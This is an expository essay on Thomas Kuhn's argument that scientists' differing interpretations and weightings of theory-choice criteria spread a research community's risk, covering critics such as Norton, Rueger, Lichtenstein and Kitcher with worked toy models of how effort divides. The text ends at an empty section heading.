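# How differences in scientists' theory-choice criteria spread a research community's risk

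## Kuhn's argument that differing judgments spread a community's risk

The risk-spreading argument in the philosophy of science is that disagreement among scientists helps their research community. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American historian and philosopher of science who had trained as a physicist, sketched it in 1970 and returned to it in 1977. On his account, scientists mostly agree that a good theory should fit the data, be consistent and explain a lot. But they understand these criteria differently and weigh them differently, so when two theories compete, some scientists back each. Kuhn suggested that this keeps the community from committing entirely to a single theory that may be wrong.

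Kuhn gave the suggestion only a few sentences each time he made it. It was part of a reply to critics, and it is easier to understand in the context of that dispute.

### Paradigms and the charge of irrationalism

Kuhn became interested in history while using historical case studies to teach science to humanities students at Harvard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Thomas Kuhn* describes how Aristotle's scientific writings bewildered him at first, then made sense more or less suddenly once he stopped reading them in the light of later science. He concluded that a theory isn't unscientific just because scientists later rejected it.

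In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) built a general picture of science on this. The book's preface defines a paradigm as a scientific achievement that everyone in a field recognizes and that for a time gives its practitioners model problems and solutions. Newton's mechanics is an example. Researchers who share a paradigm solve puzzles rather than argue about foundations, an activity Kuhn calls normal science. When theory and observation fail to match (an anomaly), they expect ordinary work to resolve the mismatch, and it usually does. Sometimes an anomaly persists until the community senses that something has gone wrong, which Kuhn calls a crisis. A crisis may end in a revolution, in which the community gives up one paradigm for another.

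Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, and he reports that one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses. For theory choice, the important parts of a paradigm are the achievement and the commitments that come with it: equations, pictures of how the world works (such as heat as the motion of small parts) and standards for judging theories. Scientific communities can be much smaller than names like Copernicus and Einstein suggest. Kuhn had in mind specialist groups of perhaps a hundred people, and he thought revolutions happen regularly in groups of fewer than twenty-five. In groups this small, the number of people working on each theory is fairly concrete.

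In 1962, Kuhn argued that proof cannot settle the choice between an old paradigm and a new one. The two sides try to persuade each other, and a scientist who resists the new theory for life violates no scientific standard. His example was Joseph Priestley, the chemist who kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly give off, after most chemists had moved to the oxygen theory. Kuhn thought Priestley was unreasonable to hold out for so long, but denied that a historian could find the point at which holding out became illogical.

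Imre Lakatos said this view turned theory choice into mob psychology, and other philosophers accused Kuhn of glorifying subjectivity. In 1970 an exasperated Kuhn called the idea that he was defending irrationality in science "not only absurd but vaguely obscene". *Kuhnian lessons for the social epistemology of science* (2024) explains that he saw himself as correcting the prevailing theory of rationality. Many philosophers of the time thought of rationality as a set of rules that any individual could apply to reach the right answer. Kuhn thought no such procedure was in sight for choosing theories, because nobody had stated the criteria unambiguously or found a formula for combining them. He wanted to look for the rationality of science in what the group does.

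In the Postscript to the book's second edition, Kuhn answers his critics in two ways. First, he argues that standards can shape a group even when its members apply them differently. For centuries, accurate representation was a leading value in painting. Painters did not all paint alike during that time, but painting changed drastically once artists abandoned that value. Second, he argues that differing judgments spread the community's risk.

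### The criteria, and two ways of differing over them

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn (1977) lists five characteristics of a good theory. He doesn't claim the list is complete, and he stresses that it is conventional.

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory should agree with existing experiments and observations. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston theorists had scarcely attempted to do.
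- Consistency: the theory should not contradict itself or the accepted theories of related matters. Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy did poorly on the second count. The physics of the day explained falling stones and water pumps by means of a stationary earth at the center of things, and Copernicus had the earth moving.
- Scope: the theory's consequences should reach well beyond the observations it was built to explain. Copernicus claimed something like this in a preface that the philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, quotes at length. The earth's motion accounts for the planets' paths across the sky, and it also accounts for why Mars looks as big as Jupiter when it shines all night and is hard to pick out among lesser stars at other times.
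- Simplicity: the theory should bring order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. To explain the rough features of planetary motion, such as the way planets periodically seem to move backward, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and the older, earth-centered system of Ptolemy needed two.
- Fruitfulness: the theory should lead to new phenomena, or to relationships that nobody had noticed. John Dalton's atomic theory made the laws of constant and multiple proportions common property among chemists, including chemists who did not believe in atoms.

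Two scientists can accept every item on this list and still part ways, and they can do it by two different routes.

One way scientists come to differ is by interpreting the same criterion differently. Copernicus used fewer circles than Ptolemy for the rough picture, but calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system. Astronomers' job was to calculate positions, so the most natural measure of simplicity for them was the amount of calculation, but Kepler and Galileo were swayed by the smaller number of circles. Scientists can also disagree about consistency. Early in the twentieth century, physicists had a patchwork account of the atom, now called the old quantum theory, that fitted many measurements but was hard to reconcile with the rest of physics. Einstein found the inconsistency intolerable, while Niels Bohr thought normal research would resolve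 it. Kuhn thought that judgments of simplicity, consistency and plausibility often vary greatly from person to person, while judgments of accuracy are fairly stable.

Scientists can also reach different judgments by weighting the criteria differently. Suppose two astronomers in 1550 agree on what simplicity and consistency mean. They also agree that Copernicus's system is simpler and that Ptolemy's is more consistent. They can still choose differently because one of them gives simplicity more weight.

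The two routes are sometimes hard to tell apart. Phlogiston theorists could explain why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do, and oxygen theorists could not. Each theory was therefore more accurate in some area, and a chemist had to decide whether weights or resemblances mattered more. Chemists who decided differently could be described as disagreeing about what accuracy is or about how much each part of it counts. The distinction is still worth keeping, because settling one kind of disagreement need not settle the other. A community that agreed on a precise definition of simplicity could still disagree about how much simplicity matters.

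### The argument premise by premise

The Postscript version is short enough to lay out in steps:

1. Most anomalies give way to ordinary research, and most new theories turn out to be wrong.
2. If every member of a community treated each anomaly as a crisis, or embraced each new theory that a colleague put forward, science would cease.
3. If nobody ever reacted to an anomaly or a new theory in a risky way, there would be few revolutions or none.
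4. A shared rule that fixes the choice gives everyone who follows it the same answer.
5. Shared values, which influence the choice without fixing it, allow different answers.
6. So relying on shared values may be the community's way of distributing risk.

In 1977 Kuhn imagined that philosophers had found the rule they were looking for to choose between theories. All scientists who followed it would switch theories at the same moment. If the rule set a low standard for accepting a theory, the community would move from one attractive theory to the next without giving the older one time to match the newer one's attractions. If it set a high standard, nobody would take up an unproven theory, so nobody would do the work needed to show its worth. An intermediate standard does not obviously help, because everyone would still keep the old theory until the new one met the standard, and then switch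 together.

The first premise is an empirical claim that Kuhn doesn't support with a count, though historians of science are unlikely to dispute it. The second and third describe extremes, and establish that a community should avoid having either everyone or no one jump to a new theory. That leaves a very wide range in between.

The fourth premise is the weak one, because scientists can all follow the same rule and still work on different theories. For example, they could each toss a coin between the two leading theories, or join whichever theory is short of people given how promising it looks. Kuhn's premise excludes only a rule that uses the evidence to pick the one best theory for everybody to work on. His opponents wanted roughly this kind of rule, so the premise is enough for his argument against them. But the argument doesn't show that loose criteria are the only way, or the best way,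 to divide a community's effort.

"Choosing" a theory is also ambiguous. A scientist can pursue a theory, meaning work on it, without accepting it, meaning believe it or treat it as established. Kuhn blurs this distinction by speaking of embracing theories and of reacting to them. To spread risk, a community only needs its members to pursue different theories. In *Risk and diversification in theory choice*, Rueger (1996) divides the problem along these lines. He asks how it can be rational to work on a theory that does not yet meet the standards for a good one, and how a community gets diversity if each member rationally works on the best theory. Kuhn and the philosopher Philip Kitcher took these puzzles to show how much the community matters in science. Rueger answers that choosing a theory involves cognitive risk, and that taking this risk into account can solve both puzzles.

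The philosopher Lichtenstein, who broadly follows Kuhn's account of the criteria, argues from cases in sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is best now often disagree instead about which will be best later, or which deals with the most important data. This seems right, and it makes Kuhn's argument easier to believe. It makes sense to say that half a community should see whether they can develop the less well supported theory, whereas it's a bit odd to say they should believe it for the good of the group.

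Kuhn's best illustration is Copernicus. By Kuhn's account, the sun-centered system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Norton rates Copernicus's accuracy a little higher, because he had newer observations, but thinks a Ptolemaic astronomer could have matched it by adjusting the older system. On either account, someone who cared only about accuracy had little reason to switch. The people who made the theory accurate had adopted it for other reasons, particularly simplicity, and Kuhn thinks Copernicus's work might have been forgotten without them.

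The minority theory in this case is known to have succeeded. For every one that did, presumably many others took up somebody's career and failed. Kuhn's argument allows for these failures, just as insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. But one success can't show that the benefit of spreading risk justified the work spent on the theories that failed.

### Shared values and other sources of diversity

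D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, ranks this argument among Kuhn's profoundest and calls it "sadly neglected". D'Agostino points out that the values in Kuhn's argument give natural scientists as a whole a sense of community, because many disciplines share them. They also sustain a healthy diversity within a single discipline, because its members apply them differently.

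*Kuhnian lessons for the social epistemology of science* describes what a community loses without diversity of judgment. Even the best-confirmed theory may be wrong, and a community that has put all its effort there has nothing to fall back on. Concentrating the effort can also end work on alternatives before anyone has developed them enough to see their worth. The first loss matters only if the leading theory fails, but the second can matter even if that theory does well, because a neglected alternative might have done better.

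Besides differently applied values, a community can be kept diverse by exemplars, Kuhn's term for the solved problems from which students learn their trade. A solved problem doesn't come with instructions about which of its features to copy, so two people who learned from the same one can apply it to new problems in different ways. Even rules can leave people room to differ, if they only forbid. A rule like "do not contradict well-established measurements" excludes some theories but doesn't specify which of the others to work on, so a whole community can obey it and still spread out over all the theories it permits.

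Kuhn's contrast between rules and values looks too sharp, because some rules also leave scientists a lot of room to differ. Values sometimes leave none, since a theory that beats its rivals on every criterion wins however a scientist weighs them. What matters about any standard is how much freedom it leaves the people who share it, whether it is called a rule or a value. Kuhn's conclusion about spreading risk holds up fairly well after this correction, which removes only the suggestion that values are special.

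### What the word "may" leaves open

Kuhn makes this claim tentatively. In the Postscript, he writes that individual variation "may serve functions essential to science" and that relying on shared values "may be" the community's way of distributing risk. He goes further in the 1977 essay, but still says only that the looseness of the criteria may be indispensable.

Kuhn claims that differing judgments serve a function, and it is easy to read too much into such claims. If campers like to go to bed at different hours, somebody is usually awake to watch the fire. Their differences produce a real benefit, but the campers don't differ in order to guard the fire, and nothing guarantees that anyone will be awake if it spreads.

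Kuhn traces scientists' different judgments to personality and biography, and a person's biography has no particular connection with what the community needs. He describes no process that would adjust the amount of variation, such as communities with too little of it dying out, or teachers noticing a shortage and encouraging more. If anything, training reduces it. Kuhn says that members of a scientific community have had similar educations, absorbed the same literature and drawn many of the same lessons from it, so their professional judgment is relatively unanimous. The variation that spreads the risk is whatever remains after this training. There could be far too little of it, or too much, or it could come in the wrong place, with scientists disagreeing about small matters but all taking the same large risk.

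The argument supports the modest claim that disagreement among competent scientists is not evidence that any of them is being irrational, and that it may well benefit the community. This is enough to answer the charge of irrationalism. But it doesn't establish how many people should work on the less promising theory, or that a community left to itself will come close to the right number.

### Norton's objection to calling the criteria values

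Norton thinks the defense fails at a more basic level, because of the word "values". Kuhn begins the 1977 essay by talking about "characteristics" and "criteria", but some ten pages in he starts calling them "values". Norton considers this change harmful for two reasons.

Norton thinks Kuhn concedes the charge of irrationalism when he answers it by saying that values guide scientists. People normally prize values for their own sake, but simplicity in science should be a means, since scientists look for simple theories in the hope of getting closer to the truth. People also choose their values, within wide limits. A pacifist and a militarist can agree on all the facts and still have no way to settle their disagreement about killing. Scientists can't choose in this way which criteria lead to true theories, because the world determines which ones work. Deciding to value the reading of entrails,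 for example, wouldn't make it a good guide to the truth.

In an earlier, blunter seminar note at the University of Pittsburgh (2011), Norton asks the reader to pick a crazy cult with an elaborate doctrine. Its members share values, find them vague, weigh them against one another and argue energetically. Everything in Kuhn's account of theory choice applies to them. This is awkward for some of Kuhn's defenders. According to *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, for instance, Kuhn holds that a rational choice is simply one based on the values that characterize the activity, and the cultists' choices would seem to meet that standard.

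Kuhn could answer much of this. In a sentence that Norton quotes in a footnote, he says that scientists learn these values partly from experience and that the values evolve with it, so scientists don't pick them at will. He also thought it mattered which values they hold. He calls accuracy the most nearly decisive of the criteria, because scientists are particularly unwilling to give up predictive and explanatory power, and he describes commitment to the shared values as constitutive of science. On his view, then, a cult that cares nothing for accuracy isn't doing science at all.

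The best reply, though, is that the risk-spreading argument doesn't need the word "values". All six steps above still hold if "criteria" replaces it. The argument requires that the standards influence a choice without dictating it, and Norton accepts that criteria can do this. He would add that a criterion such as simplicity stands in for background facts, so when two scientists disagree about how much simplicity should count in some case, at least one of them probably has the facts wrong. Even if that's true, as long as nobody knows which of them is mistaken, the community still has people on both theories, which spreads its risk just as well as if neither were mistaken.

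Even a firm realist seems to need Kuhn's point that scientists' judgments can differ. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey agrees with Norton that Kuhn doesn't ground his values, and proposes to treat the norms of scientific method as reliable means of getting at the truth. But he grants that scientists must still judge which norms are relevant to a case and how much each one matters.

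Part of the objection survives. Spreading risk helps only if some of the options have a decent chance of success. A cult that divides its efforts evenly among six interpretations of a false prophecy gains nothing by spreading its risk. Kuhn's argument assumes that the theories scientists favor, under one weighting of the criteria or another, are worth pursuing, but he never argued for this. He wrote that he had "no answer at all" to why science keeps producing better techniques for prediction and control, and he took this to be another way of saying that he hadn't solved the problem of induction.

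## How different weightings send scientists to different theories

Kuhn did not assign numbers to his criteria, but a numerical toy example makes it easier to see when different weightings divide a community.

Suppose scientists are choosing between two theories and only accuracy and simplicity matter. Each theory has a score between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and everyone agrees on the scores. Theory 1 leads by 0.3 on accuracy, and Theory 2 leads by 0.2 on simplicity. Each scientist gives accuracy a weight w between 0 and 1, gives simplicity the remaining 1 − w, and picks the theory with the higher weighted total. A scientist therefore picks Theory 1 when 0.3w > 0.2(1 − w), or w > 0.4.

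If twenty scientists give accuracy weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, the twelve with weights above 0.4 choose Theory 1 and the other eight choose Theory 2. If their weights all lie between 0.5 and 0.7, all twenty choose Theory 1, even though they still disagree about how much accuracy matters.

Variation divides a community only if some weights fall on each side of the threshold, and the amount of variation is a poor guide to whether they do. Twenty scientists with weights between 0.35 and 0.45 split ten to ten, even though their weights vary less than those of the group that agreed unanimously.

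The threshold also moves as evidence comes in. If Theory 1 leads by a on accuracy and Theory 2 leads by b on simplicity, the threshold is b/(a + b). Suppose some awkward measurements cut Theory 1's lead on accuracy from 0.3 to 0.1. The threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.67, and the three communities respond very differently:

| Weights on accuracy | Theory 1 : Theory 2 when the accuracy lead is 0.3 | Theory 1 : Theory 2 when the accuracy lead is 0.1 |
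|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 12 : 8 | 7 : 13 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 : 0 | 3 : 17 |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 10 : 10 | 0 : 20 |

In the community with the widest range of weights, five people change theories. In the community with weights between 0.5 and 0.7, seventeen do, which is close to the mass switching that Kuhn feared from a shared rule. A wide range of weights makes it less likely that most of a community will switch at once. Whether twelve to eight is a good split depends on how much each extra person improves a theory's chances.

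### Different readings of one criterion

Scientists who give the criteria the same weights can still choose different theories if they interpret one criterion differently. Suppose all twenty scientists give each criterion a weight of 0.5 but disagree about simplicity, as astronomers did about Copernicus's theory. Ten count circles and find Theory 2 simpler by 0.4. The other ten count hours of calculation and find the theories equally simple. For all twenty, Theory 1's advantage in accuracy is 0.15 after weighting. The first ten choose Theory 2 because its weighted advantage in simplicity is 0.2. The other ten choose Theory 1 because they see no difference in simplicity to offset its greater accuracy.

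Here too, with equal weights, a theory's lead on simplicity has to exceed 0.3 before any scientist chooses it. If the scientists who judged simplicity by counting circles had found a lead of 0.2, they would have chosen the same theory as the others, and the disagreement about what simplicity means would not have affected anyone's choice.

It can be impossible to tell from scientists' choices which kind of disagreement they have. A circle-counter with equal weights prefers Theory 2 by 0.05. A scientist who thinks Theory 2 is simpler by only 0.2, but gives accuracy a weight of just 0.3, prefers it by the same amount. Someone would have to ask the two scientists about their criteria to tell these cases apart.

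The weights depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, because there is no natural unit for comparing a gain in simplicity with a gain in accuracy. Doubling the simplicity scale would move the threshold in the original example from 0.4 to 0.57, but nobody would change their mind as long as the scientists' weights were adjusted to match. A weight of 0.4 therefore means nothing by itself, and each scientist's choice depends on whether their weight is above or below the threshold.

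### Working on a theory and believing it

The eight scientists who "choose" Theory 2 in the example spread the community's risk as long as they work on it, whether or not they believe it.

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between pursuing a theory and accepting it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that the reasons for accepting a theory are mainly evidence and confirmation. Pursuing a theory involves making it more precise, applying it to new cases and deriving consequences to test.

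Laudan also proposed one standard for accepting a theory and another for pursuing it. A theory is acceptable if it has solved problems effectively so far. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, states that under Laudan's standard for pursuit, it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than any rival. So a young theory that has solved little but is improving quickly can be worth working on before it is worth accepting.

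Von Eckardt criticizes this rule, as do Duerr and Fischer, who point to the history of general relativity. Einstein's theory attracted intense work from 1915 until the late 1920s, then stagnated until it revived in the mid-1950s. If a high rate of progress were necessary for pursuit, general relativity would not have been worth pursuing while it stagnated. A theory can also progress slowly because few people work on it, so a community that followed the rule strictly might abandon a theory because some of its members already had.

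The rule also fails to spread risk when scientists agree about which theory is progressing fastest, because they should then all work on that one. Separating pursuit from acceptance allows scientists who share the same beliefs to work on different theories, but it gives nobody a reason to choose the theory that fewer people are pursuing.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, similarly questions whether it is rational to work on a theory one considers inferior. Presumably, it is rational to believe the better-supported theory because one wants true beliefs. But someone who wants true beliefs should apparently also work on that theory, since developing a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. Kitcher thinks that working on the inferior theory begins to look rational only when the scientist belongs to a community where others are working on the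 better one.

This seems slightly too strong, because even a person working alone may pursue an option other than the one they believe is most likely to be right. Someone who thinks their lost keys are probably in the car may still check a coat pocket first, because it takes two seconds. Testing a false theory can also produce the true belief that it is false. But Kitcher is right that this difference between belief and pursuit does nothing to divide the labor. A thousand people in the same position, each searching alone, would all check the coat pocket. Magnus (2014), in *Science and Rationality for One and All*, makes the point with a thousand scientist-hermits, who would each explore the most promising approaches, repeat one another's work and neglect the approaches that look bad but have hidden potential.

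### Disputes about promise that look like disputes about success

Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that scientists often disagree about which theory is worth pursuing rather than which is true. A theory may appeal to them for its method, its likely future success or the questions it addresses.

Lichtenstein's best case comes from 1960s geology. Surveys had found odd magnetic patterns in the rock around mid-ocean ridges. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, explained them by combining the controversial ideas that new ocean floor forms at the ridges and spreads outward, and that the earth's magnetic poles reverse from time to time. Together, these ideas implied that the ocean floor has stripes of rock with alternating magnetic directions. Researchers at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Laboratory preferred models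 with no spreading and no reversals, in which strongly magnetic material had welled up through cracks in the crust.

The Lamont researchers had good reason to object, because some samples from near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, many of which they had collected themselves, seemed far too old for a place where the ocean floor was supposed to be new. Lichtenstein suggests that both sides could agree this was a serious problem. They differed over whether a model had to account for these data right away or could leave them for later. Harry Hess, who had originated the spreading hypothesis, concluded that some of the samples were mislabeled or misdated. He was partly right. One team had dated a piece of basalt at about 30 million years old, but the corrected figure was 3 million. Other samples did have unexpected ages, and geologists later had to complicate the theory to account for them.

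In terms of the toy example, the two camps could have agreed on every current score and still split, because one gave more weight to the scores it expected in ten years. Lichtenstein doesn't deny that the Lamont researchers also found sea-floor spreading less plausible, but claims that this mattered less directly than their preference for working from data. Part of the support for this claim is Lamont scientist James Heirtzler's recollection that the laboratory was "data-oriented" and that spreading had seemed remote from its daily work. People's memories of why they resisted a theory that won are not the best evidence, but this one fits what the laboratory did at the time.

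Lichtenstein also complicates Kuhn's favorite example. Many sixteenth-century astronomers admired Copernicus for getting rid of the equant, a device in Ptolemaic astronomy that made a planet's motion uniform only when seen from a point off the center of its circle. By Kuhn's reasoning, these admirers should have been especially likely to adopt the sun-centered system. But Tycho Brahe and a group of astronomers at Wittenberg tried to use Copernicus's techniques in systems that kept the earth at the center. They shared his taste for mathematical harmony but didn't think it required a moving earth.

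The toy example is limited because it treats theories as packages that a scientist must accept or reject whole. In practice, scientists can borrow the attractive part of a rival theory and keep the rest of their own. A community may then have more than two options, and people who weigh simplicity heavily need not all choose the same one.

Sometimes there is no rival theory. When the geneticist Barbara McClintock proposed in the mid-twentieth century that genetic material could move within the chromosomes of maize, nobody had a competing explanation of the pigment patterns she studied. Most geneticists worked on other data. Lichtenstein thinks McClintock followed an unusual rule of paying attention to the one kernel that doesn't fit, while her colleagues preferred to count kernels and look for simple regularities.

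McClintock's case suggests that scientists don't automatically spread risk by working on different questions. Success in one area doesn't make a failure in an unrelated area less damaging. McClintock's work did provide some insurance because it bore on her colleagues' shared assumption that genes stay put. Where research topics don't overlap in this way, a field can look diverse and still have only one answer to each of its main questions.

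### Weighing promise against cost

Duerr and Fischer treat a reasonable judgment about whether to pursue an idea as a kind of cost-benefit analysis. Scientists weigh the virtues the idea can reasonably be expected to develop, such as accuracy, explanatory power, coherence with other knowledge and the ability to generate new research, against the mental effort of developing it and what they give up by neglecting the alternatives.

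Simplicity can count on both sides of this calculation, because a simple theory may explain more with fewer assumptions and also takes less work to use. Philosophers argue about whether simplicity is a reason to believe a theory, but hardly anyone disputes that it makes research easier. Analogies with familiar areas also make research easier, because they let researchers reuse tools they already have.

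An idea can also be worth pursuing whether or not it is true. Before physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the particle or ruled it out. A scientist who thought the Higgs boson probably didn't exist could still have had excellent reasons to look for it.

In Duerr and Fischer's account, evaluators compare ideas using a "virtue matrix", a list of virtues with a relative weight for each. This resembles the weights in the toy example, except that they think the weighing usually can't be turned into a calculation. Evaluators have to adjust the weights until they fit the scientific achievements they regard as exemplary and broader views about how science works, so the weights aren't a matter of taste. For example, someone whose weights would make Newtonian mechanics look like a poor theory should probably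 reconsider them.

Duerr and Fischer present this as an improvement on Kuhn, who they think left the weighing irreducibly subjective. They accept that careful evaluators can reach different conclusions, and they cite risk spreading as a reason to pursue several lines of research at once. But they expect most evaluators to choose similar exemplars, which would tend to make their weights converge.

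These claims are in some tension. As the toy example shows, converging weights can put everybody on the same side of a threshold, so the more successfully the method removes arbitrary differences, the less variation it may leave for spreading risk. Duerr and Fischer suggest that the community could avoid this by setting a minimum standard and supporting every idea that meets it, rather than only the highest-ranked one. That would work, but the division would then come from the community's policy rather than from differences between its members. Real scientists also differ in training and equipment, which makes a given theory harder for some to pursue than for others, and this could divide them even if their weights were identical.

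### Rueger's alternative: differences over risk

The discussion so far has assumed that scientists divide because they judge the theories differently. Rueger instead explains the division by cognitive risk, which is roughly the chance that the work will end in error or in nothing. Rueger cites Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a standard work of decision theory. A simple example in the style of that field shows how attitudes to risk can divide people who agree about everything else.

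Suppose an established theory is certain to solve ten more problems. A new theory has one chance in four of solving fifty, and otherwise will solve none. On average, the new theory solves 12.5. A scientist who goes by the average will work on the new theory, even while expecting it to fail. A more cautious scientist might value each additional solved problem less than the one before, for example by taking the square root of the number solved. The established theory is then worth about 3.2 and the new one about 1.8 on average, so the cautious scientist stays with the established theory. Both scientists have the same evidence and the same criteria, and it would be hard to call either irrational.

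On Kuhn's account, scientists in the minority usually think their theory is better, or will be, but in this example everyone can agree that the new theory will probably fail. Kuhn's kind of division would also disappear if scientists came to interpret and weigh the criteria identically, while a division over risk would remain. If Rueger is right, each scientist's choice can make sense without appeal to the good of the group.

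But rational scientists won't necessarily choose different theories. Other powers of the number of problems solved can replace the square root, with lower powers representing more caution. A scientist prefers the new theory only when the power is above about 0.86. If every scientist is more cautious than that, all of them will work on the established theory. This is the same threshold problem that arises with the weight on accuracy.

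The two explanations are compatible, and Kuhn himself wrote of scientists who react to anomalies "in high-risk ways". Risk seems to better explain why someone would take up a theory they know is unlikely to succeed. It is a weaker explanation for people like Copernicus and Hess, who seem to have thought they were right.

Magnus applies the argument from risk to what scientists believe as well as what they work on. He doubts that a community can rely on scientists who develop a theory while remaining agnostic about it, because they might not work hard enough. Besides, someone who has equipped a laboratory and hired staff on the assumption that a theory is true, and who acts on that assumption every day, arguably does believe it. If Magnus is right, a community can't easily divide the work without affecting what its members believe.

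He argues that people with the same evidence can rationally hold different beliefs, because believing a falsehood and missing a truth are different mistakes, and people can reasonably differ in how much they care about each. Suppose the evidence gives one theory a 45 percent chance of being true and its rival 35 percent. Jane would gain 3 units from correctly believing the first theory and lose 1 from wrongly believing it, so believing it has an expected value of 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 1, or 0.8. Sarah would gain and lose the same amounts from believing the rival, which gives her an expected value of 0.4. If each would gain only 1 unit from correctly believing the other's theory and lose 1 from wrongly believing it, neither has reason to switch.

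Magnus adds that scientists must stay honest about the evidence, so Jane may dispute how much an anomaly matters but not that it exists. Still, many epistemologists would object that Sarah believes something she should regard as probably false. The argument is more convincing for pursuing a theory than for believing it, because working on an unlikely theory needs less defending. His worry about agnostic scientists is also partly a claim about psychology, and plenty of people work hard on projects they expect to fail.

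A more practical difficulty is that risk can push everyone toward the same theory. O'Connor (2017) reports an argument by Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman that risky research has a free-rider problem, because each scientist benefits when somebody explores the unlikely options but would prefer that somebody else do it. Career incentives can add to this problem. In a model by Gross (2024), a community that can't tell whether a project failed through bad luck or laziness ends up rewarding safe projects. Even scientists with very different tastes for risk might then all work on the established theory.

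## How much division of effort a community needs

Kuhn left open how many scientists should work on the less promising theory. In 1990, Kitcher tried to calculate the number by treating scientists as a resource that a community divides among its projects. The approach comes from economics. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, traces it to an 1879 note by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who was advising an official responsible for dividing resources among scientists.

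Kitcher starts with a fable about the end of the phlogiston theory. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence favors phlogiston over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. Once the news spreads, every rational chemist in Europe changes sides. None of them makes a mistake, but a ruler who wanted the truth and could assign chemists' work would have kept some of them on each theory, because the evidence for the two was nearly equal.

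Kuhn worried about scientists switching theories all at once. Kitcher thinks a community also sometimes needs people working on a theory that everyone could reasonably agree is worse. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if the geophysical arguments made that an unreasonable choice for du Toit.

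### The best split between two methods

Kitcher's second example is about choosing methods, because the mathematics is easier for methods than for theories. Chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out structures, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model building could have worked, so they still have not found the structure.

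Each method has a return function, which gives the probability that the method succeeds if n people work on it. The simpler of Kitcher's two versions is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's prospects, meaning its chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how much each person helps. With k = 0.1, each new chemist closes about a tenth of the gap between the method's current chance and p, so each adds a little less than the one before. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure is the sum of the two methods' chances.

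Suppose n of the N chemists use method 1 and the rest use method 2. Moving another chemist to method 1 is worthwhile as long as it adds more there than it takes away from method 2. At the best split the two rates are equal:

p1·k·e^(−kn) = p2·k·e^(−k(N − n))

Canceling k and taking logarithms gives ln p1 − kn = ln p2 − k(N − n), and so

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2)/2k

If the calculated number of people for method 1 is N or more, everybody should use that method. A community should therefore divide only if ln p1 − ln p2 < kN. Division is more likely to help if there are many people, each of them makes a real difference, or the two methods have similar prospects.

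With twenty chemists, k = 0.1, and prospects of 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, the formula gives 12.6, so about thirteen chemists should use X-rays and seven should build models. The X-ray group then has a 0.364 chance of success and the model builders have a 0.151 chance, for a total of 0.515. If all twenty used X-rays, the chance would be 0.432. The seven model builders would add only 0.069 by joining the X-ray group, less than half of what they add by building models.

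The exact split doesn't matter much. With ten to fifteen chemists on X-rays, the community stays within one percentage point of the maximum. Any division with at least six chemists on X-rays does better than having all twenty work on them.

The size of the community matters more. With these prospects, six chemists should all use X-rays, and only the seventh should start building models. After that, newcomers should split equally between the two methods, since the formula can also be written n = N/2 + (ln p1 − ln p2)/2k. The better method should have about five more people than the other whether the community has twenty members or two hundred. This result requires k to be the same for both methods.

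Chemists who each want to be in the group that finds the structure won't divide this way, because they will all join the X-ray group. A chemist working alone has a 0.048 chance of finding it with X-rays and 0.029 with models. Knowing what the others are doing doesn't change the choice, because with thirteen chemists on X-rays and seven on models, the X-ray group is still more than twice as likely to succeed.

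### Kuhn's mechanism against the optimum

Differences in how the chemists weight accuracy and simplicity could produce nearly the best split. If X-rays lead by 0.3 on accuracy and models lead by 0.2 on simplicity, evenly spread weights divide the chemists twelve to eight, as in the earlier example. This gives them a 0.515 chance of success, less than 0.001 below the chance with the best split.

This is luck, however. Suppose X-rays lead by 0.1 on accuracy and models lead by 0.4 on simplicity, while the prospects of the two methods stay the same. With the same evenly spread weights, four chemists now choose X-rays and sixteen choose models, and the chance of success falls to 0.404, which is lower than if everyone used the better method.

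A fair assessment of Kuhn also has to consider how a shared rule would do. Twenty chemists who all weigh accuracy and simplicity equally would all choose X-rays in the first case (0.432) and models in the second (0.259). The varied community does better in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, it averages 0.46, while the uniform community averages 0.35. The varied community even does better on average than one that always puts everyone on the better method. Variation therefore gives some protection when the criteria favor the worse method.

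Kuhn's mechanism doesn't connect the spread of weights to the prospects of the methods. The actual split depends on how far each method leads on each criterion, while the best split depends on p1, p2, k and N. Suppose the problem gets harder, so that each chemist helps only a fifth as much and k falls to 0.02. All twenty should now use X-rays, which would give a 0.165 chance of success. But the chemists' weights haven't changed, so they still divide twelve to eight, and their chance of success is 0.151.

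### Competing for credit

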